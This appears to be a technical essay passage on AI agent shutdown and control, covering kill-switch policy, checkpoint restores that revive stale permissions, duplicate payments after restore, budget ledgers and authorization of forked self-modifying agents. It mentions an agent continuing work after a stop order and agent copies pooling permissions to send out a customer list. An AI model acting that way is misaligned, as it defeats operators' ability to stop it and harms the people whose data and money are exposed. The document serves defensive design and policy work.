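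A check for inactivity is stricter than one for quiescence in one respect and looser in another. A shared worker still working under a second valid grant would fail it, but an agent could pass with a timer set to go off that night. A drill that tests the stronger claims should include difficult cases: an effect scheduled just before the stop order, a message passed between two agents at the last moment, and a job due hours later. It would also be worth disconnecting one service on purpose to see whether the control panel wrongly reports a complete stop.

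The most detailed official text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The guide uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs the executive branch to use that term instead. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

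Several of the guide's recommendations would supply what a certificate needs. Organisations should limit each agent's access, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". They should also run drills and map the ways an agent's activity could persist, which is close to listing everything that can carry old authority. For the response stage, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guide calls for preserving evidence and for shutdown policies that cover failures of controls and monitors. Before restarting agents, operators should check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

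A particular shutdown may be incomplete even if the shutdown mechanism works. For example, the mechanism can pass its test while a job from the previous run is still in a supplier's queue. The guide's list of definitions includes an agent, a control incident and a near-miss, but not a completed stop.

Its definition of a control incident also excludes many failures involving stale controllers, because the agent must have taken significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. When controller A's old "deploy" gets through, the agent is following an instruction, so the event probably wouldn't count. An agent that decides to keep working after an order to stop would more clearly count.

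Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would legally require companies that build the most powerful systems to keep a working way to slow them, pause them or switch them off. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, and Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended.

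The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill would exclude incidents during structured testing and would cover only systems offered to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began during a test of an unreleased model.

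Critics doubt that a legal requirement would help. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and go no further. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who should trigger a shutdown when a company has built someone else's model into its software, and notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services.

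Thierer's worry is partly justified here, because being able to shut down a model doesn't show that its work has ended. Like OpenAI's Control Room, a switch operated by the developer would stop the model but not a build tool already running on a customer's systems. The developer typically has no list of the customer's tokens, timers and suppliers, so it couldn't produce a certificate even if the law required one. A shutdown order could stop new decisions in thousands of sessions within seconds or minutes, which may be what an emergency calls for. Each customer would then have to find out what its sessions had left running.

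## Restarts, restored checkpoints and handover to a successor

Customers usually want to restart some of their stopped agents, and runtimes often do this from a checkpoint, a copy of the session saved earlier. The copy may contain permissions that someone has since withdrawn, and the agent won't remember what it did after the checkpoint.

### What a checkpoint brings back

Suppose the runtime saves a checkpoint at 18:00, during epoch 7, while controller A is in charge. "Deploy" is in the queue, and the agent holds a single-use approval for build 214. At 18:04 controller B takes over, which starts epoch 8. B's user cancels the deployment and tells the agent to fix the code first. At 19:00 the server crashes, and the runtime restores the checkpoint.

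If the checkpoint includes the record of who controls the session, restoring it puts A back in charge. The epoch check still works, but it compares commands with an hour-old record, so the runtime accepts those marked 7 and refuses B's, which are marked 8. The agent has "deploy" in its queue and the approval in its memory, but B's instruction is gone.

The runtime therefore has to keep some records in storage that a restore never changes.

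| Record | What happens if a restore rolls it back |
|---|---|
| Current controller and epoch | A's old commands pass, and the next takeover issues epoch 8 a second time |
| Fences and cancelled runs | The gates admit work that an operator stopped |
| Used approvals and spent budget | The agent can use them again |
| Completed effects | The agent repeats them |

The conversation and the agent's working files can go back to 18:00. But the outside records only block the deployment. The agent can't learn about the fault in the code from them, so the runtime should also add the instructions it received after 18:00, or ask B's user to repeat them.

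A runtime with separate counters for controllers and processes should raise the process counter at every restore. The old process then can't do anything even if it is still running, and B stays in charge in epoch 8.

The separate storage can fail too. If the runtime has to restore this storage from a backup, it can query each gate for the highest epoch received and start from a number well above all of them, in case the epoch from the latest takeover never reached any gate.

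This kind of fault has occurred in widely used software. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores credentials. Someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot of the database. After a restore, the token was back and nobody could revoke it.

### Why a repeated request can look new

A service that receives the same request twice can often recognise the repeat by its ID and return the first result. This works for an ordinary program that saves the ID and sends it again. A restored agent, however, writes the request again from scratch. Suppose an agent pays Bob $500 under a reference number it made up, then crashes, and the runtime restores it to a point before the payment. The agent pays again under a new number, and the bank treats this as a second payment.

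Setting the model to always choose its most probable output doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences on the processors can still change the text.

In March 2026 Zheng and colleagues tested the fault with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. In another test, the restored agent held a single-use approval it had already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both trials, while one that kept its own list of used approvals refused every attempt.

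The first result is partly due to the choice of request ID. A random reference number is meant to differ each time, so an ordinary program that generated a new one after a restore would also pay twice. The test shows that an ID from inside the restored state gives no protection, but not how often a model would change the amount or the recipient. Ten runs with one model are also too few to support the paper's claim that agents "inevitably produce different tool calls after restore".

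The paper also surveys problem reports from 12 agent frameworks.

| Framework | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when a run resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | A repeated incoming message is handled twice |
| CrewAI | 5 | A run happens twice and resends emails |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after approval |
| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside systems out of step |
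| Cursor | 4 | Undoing one agent's work also reverts another's |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | Repeated function calls |
| n8n | 3 | A retry charges a customer again |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when the agent starts its reply early |
| OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents repeat code commits |
| Vercel AI | 1 | Repeated tool calls |

None of the 12 frameworks ensures that each tool call takes effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer acknowledged that the framework's design makes its repetition of interrupted steps hard to fix. Google's documentation warns that rewinding a session can't undo outside effects. The counts don't show which framework is safest, since popular frameworks attract more reports. Some entries, such as Cursor's undo problem, also aren't about repeated requests.

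### Replay or a new branch

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is a proxy between the agent and its tools. For each irreversible call, the proxy adds an entry to an effect log, with the tool's name, its arguments and the branch of the session that made the call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It has to ignore details that naturally vary, such as a timestamp, and notice a change in what the agent is trying to do, such as a different recipient. There are then three possibilities:

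- **The call means the same as a logged one.** The proxy returns the recorded result without carrying out the call again.
- **The call means something different.** The proxy blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The call can go ahead only on an explicit new branch of the session.
- **The call relies on a used credential.** The proxy warns the agent before it tries.

If the restored agent tries to publish build 214 after the deployment service has published it, the proxy returns the earlier result. If it tries to publish build 215, the proxy requires a new branch. This allows legitimate changes of plan, since people often rewind an agent because they want it to do something else.

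In the comparison, the model can mistake a new action for one already done. If a company owes a supplier $500 on each of two invoices, the model might treat the second payment as a repeat of the first, and the agent would report an unpaid invoice as paid. A recorded result can also be out of date. If someone has rolled back build 214 since the log entry, the agent will wrongly treat it as live.

ACRFence is still only a design. Zheng and colleagues have demonstrated the fault in experiments, but they have not yet implemented the proxy or measured how often the model misjudges a call. For many effects, a runtime could avoid using the model by giving each effect a stable key, as SoundGate does, and saving the key outside the checkpoint before sending the request. It would then need the model only for effects that have no natural name.

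### Draining the old controller's work

Handing a session to a new controller raises a similar problem, because the old controller's work may be only partly finished. Suppose this time that build 214 is ready by 18:00, and the deployment tool installs it on ten servers, one at a time. When B takes over at 18:04, four servers have the new build. The tool has sent a request to the fifth but received no reply, and it hasn't contacted the other five.

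Engineers deal with unfinished work by draining, which means accepting nothing new while existing work finishes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, set out a careful version for a related problem, replacing one version of a tool while agents still have calls waiting for it. An old version passes through four states:

1. **Advertised.** Agents can discover the tool and call it.
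2. **Hidden but valid.** Agents can no longer discover it, but calls they have already prepared can still run.
3. **Draining.** Calls that the gateway has admitted may finish, and it admits no others.
4. **Stale.** No admitted call is unfinished and no outcome is unknown.

As with a takeover, the database orders each admission before or after the start of draining, so a call is admitted only if it comes before draining starts. An expired lease doesn't by itself make the old version stale, because a call may still have been having an effect when the lease ran out. Another version may take over a pending call only in the last state.

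The last rule prevents two versions from acting at once. In 20 test runs, a call was still under way on the old version. A simpler system that switched whenever the old version became unreachable ran the successor in all 20, while the draining procedure never did. When an outcome was unknown, the old version stayed in the draining state until the system received a signed resolution.

Kim and Kang's procedure is for replacing tools, not controllers, so it applies to a takeover only by analogy. The main difference is that a new tool version is supposed to continue the same work, while a new controller may have a different goal. B's user does have a different goal, and draining epoch 7 to the end would put the faulty build on all ten servers.

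### Adopt, finish or refuse

B's user has three options for the half-finished deployment.

| Choice | The five servers not yet reached | What B's user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt it | B decides, under epoch 8 | Approve the remaining steps or replace them |
| Let it finish | They receive build 214 under epoch 7 | Wait, then fix the result |
| Refuse its remaining effects | They keep the old build | Repair the mixture of old and new |

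If the build is sound, B can adopt A's job and take control of the remaining installations. The runtime should authorise them again under epoch 8, as it should when work switches to another grant, and not just change the label on A's job.

The same request can also mean different things to different controllers or tools. Kim and Kang found this in GitHub's tool server. If a request doesn't specify a new repository's visibility, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. They prepared six calls for version 1.4, then retired it and offered version 1.3 as the successor. Three calls asked for a private repository and three left the setting out.

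| Rule for pending calls | Explicitly private | Setting left out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original version may run them | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |
| The successor may run all of them | 3 of 3 ran | 3 of 3 ran, as public |
| The successor may run those whose effect stays within the original limits | 3 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |

They recommend the third rule, but only if the system named the successor and checked it for that call when the agent first prepared the call. A later approval covers only new calls. Applied strictly to sessions, this rule would prevent B from inheriting A's deployment unless someone had named B in advance. B's user could still issue a new command to install the build on the remaining servers, which limits the burden.

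Letting the work finish makes sense when leaving it half done is worse than either completing it or never starting. For example, if the new build changes the format of a shared database, servers still running the old build may stop working until they are updated. Whether a fence against epoch 7 interrupts the deployment depends on what the runtime treats as one effect. The fence doesn't stop the deployment if the gate admitted it as a whole. If the gate checks each server separately, the fence stops the deployment at the next server, so the operator has to delay the fence or make an exception for this job to let it finish.

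If the build is faulty, the best first step is to refuse A's remaining installations. At least four servers would still have the fault, and the session needs permission to restore the old build on them. B's user would therefore probably combine two of the choices, refusing the installations first and then starting a rollback under epoch 8. Nobody knows which build the fifth server has, which complicates this plan.

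### What the old epoch had reserved

After a takeover, it is unsafe for the new controller to immediately reclaim money or other limited resources that the old controller had set aside. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, from October 2026, illustrates this with two workers that share a permission for two payments. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and gives that allowance to the second worker, which pays again. Then the first payment goes through. Although each decision looked reasonable, the workers have made three payments under a permission for two.

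The paper's rule is that a new epoch "does not itself reclaim outstanding rights". Its ledger puts every unit of the budget in exactly one category, so that at any moment

issued = available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off

"In transit" covers amounts on their way to another worker. A reserved amount becomes uncertain just before the runtime sends the request, so a crash at any later point leaves it charged.

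Suppose the session is allowed to spend up to $500 on cloud servers. Under epoch 7, it has spent $120 and sent an order for up to $200, but has not yet received a reply. That leaves $180 uncommitted when B takes over.

| What the runtime learns about the order | Spent | Written off | Budget for epoch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $120 | $0 | None yet |
| The order went through and cost $150 | $270 | $0 | $230 |
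| The order never happened and never can | $120 | $0 | $380 |
| Nothing, and the operator gives up | $120 | $200 | $180 |

In the first row, once the runtime has fenced epoch 7, it can't pass on even the idle $180 until every operation from that epoch either has an outcome or has been written off by the operator. But the rules allow the runtime to move idle money into a separate allocation before it raises the epoch, which is worth doing if B needs to spend straight away.

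Before the runtime can return the $200, the gateway must have a fence that stops the order from arriving late, and it must certify that it never accepted that exact order. The certification is needed because the gateway may have accepted the order before the fence was in place. Once the operator writes off an amount, it never returns to the budget, even if a receipt turns up later, so a cautious write-off can permanently reduce what the session can spend.

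The paper proves that spending stays within the limit if every payment passes through the gateway and the gateway can enforce a maximum charge. Its tests ran two processes with a local database and deliberate crashes, but no real payment provider. They caught a faulty version that refunded money after a timeout.

### When nobody knows whether an effect happened

The simplest response at the fifth server is to resend the request. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this blind retry and contrast it with reconciliation, in which the agent treats the outcome as unknown until it gets evidence from the service. As with the lost payment reply, the lack of a response doesn't show that the request failed.

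Making the same payment twice does harm, though installing the same build twice may do little. Wang and colleagues report results from two 2026 benchmarks. In UndoBench, blind retry after a lost reply duplicated outside effects in 53 per cent of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress or that the system had redelivered in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes. Adding an ID to every write, so that the service could recognise a repeat, reduced the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. These rates measure what agents do after a reply goes missing, not how often replies go missing in ordinary use.

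Retrying with the original ID is a reasonable compromise if the service keeps a record of IDs and the runtime has saved the original outside the agent's memory. Otherwise the successor should reconcile. The recovery procedure in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* reconciles roughly as follows.

```
recover(effect):
    if our records prove it was never sent:
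        return its reservation
    ask the gateway about effect.key
    if the gateway has a receipt:
        record the effect and its actual cost
    else if the gateway blocks the old request
            and certifies that it never accepted it:
        return the reservation
    else:
        keep the reservation and ask again later,
        or write it off
```

A "not found" reply from the deployment service isn't enough to justify starting the rollback, because A's installation request may still be on its way. If B's user restores the old build on the fifth server immediately, A's request could arrive afterwards and install build 214 over it. The successor should first have the service refuse any further requests from epoch 7, then ask which build is on the fifth server, and only then start the rollback.

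A successor shouldn't reuse the old call, even when its outcome is known. In Kim and Kang's procedure, the original call stays used up after someone resolves its outcome. The agent has to prepare a new call and get any required approval again.

Going back to a checkpoint may not help much. Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude to judge 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from their transcripts. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it placed the fault in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake. The researchers did not confirm these judgments with reruns. The runs took place in sandboxes where agents hardly touched outside systems, so the study doesn't test reconciliation.

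### Which copy keeps the authority

A restore can also leave two agents where there was one. If a server is slow but still running and the runtime restores its session elsewhere, both copies have the same history, code and tokens. Some systems, such as agents that edit their own code and keep several promising versions, make copies on purpose. If an agent with a budget of 100 units makes two copies and each inherits its permissions, the two copies can spend 200 units in total.

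In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) treat each version of an agent as a new generation with its own number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. A ledger outside the agents records which generations are active and what each may do, so a copy gains no authority from having the same code as an authorised agent.

| Event | Who may act afterwards | Limit |
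|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The new generation | What the old one had left |
| Fork | The copies, but not the original | Together, what the original had left |
| Rollback | A new generation with the old code | What the current one has left |
| Revocation of an ancestor | None of its descendants | Nothing, without an independent new grant |

If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies might receive 40 and 30 of the remaining 70. In the prototype, only one copy can hold the permission to deploy. The ledger retires the original and activates its successors in a single transaction, so a crash can't leave both generations active. If the slow server in the first example resumes, the ledger rejects its next effect.

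A rollback restores the old code but not the old budget. The new generation also needs fresh evidence and approval, because those for the earlier version don't carry over. The approval has to come from a party the agent doesn't control, so an agent can't approve its own successor by running a second copy of itself.

Revocation has to reach copies that are offline. Each generation carries a list A of identifiers for itself, its ancestors and the original grant. The ledger keeps a permanent list C of the identifiers that someone has revoked. A generation can act only if the two have nothing in common:

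A ∩ C = ∅

A copy that reconnects after a week therefore fails the check the next time it attempts an effect, even if nobody knew it existed. Retiring a generation in the ordinary way doesn't add it to C, so its successors keep working.

Copies can also combine their permissions to do something neither is allowed to do alone. For example, if one may read the customer list and the other may send email outside the company, together they could send the list out. The rules require a single valid grant for the whole action, and copies can't create one by cooperating. The gate can enforce this only if it can tell that the email contains the customer list, which the design assumes it can.

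The evidence is stronger on consistency than on practical use. Zhu and Wang's main proofs rest on ten assumptions, including that every effect passes through a gate and that the ledger records every generation's parent. The prototype made the expected decision in 32 prepared cases, each run through two interfaces. It also correctly handled crashes at 16 points and 32 sequences of competing requests. A separate checker accepted all 64 records of the prepared cases and rejected 28 that the researchers had altered. The researchers repeated the 32 cases with two publicly available self-modifying systems, using one changed version of each. The prototype doesn't verify signatures or the identity of whoever calls it, so a real deployment would have to add both checks before it could keep out a forged successor.
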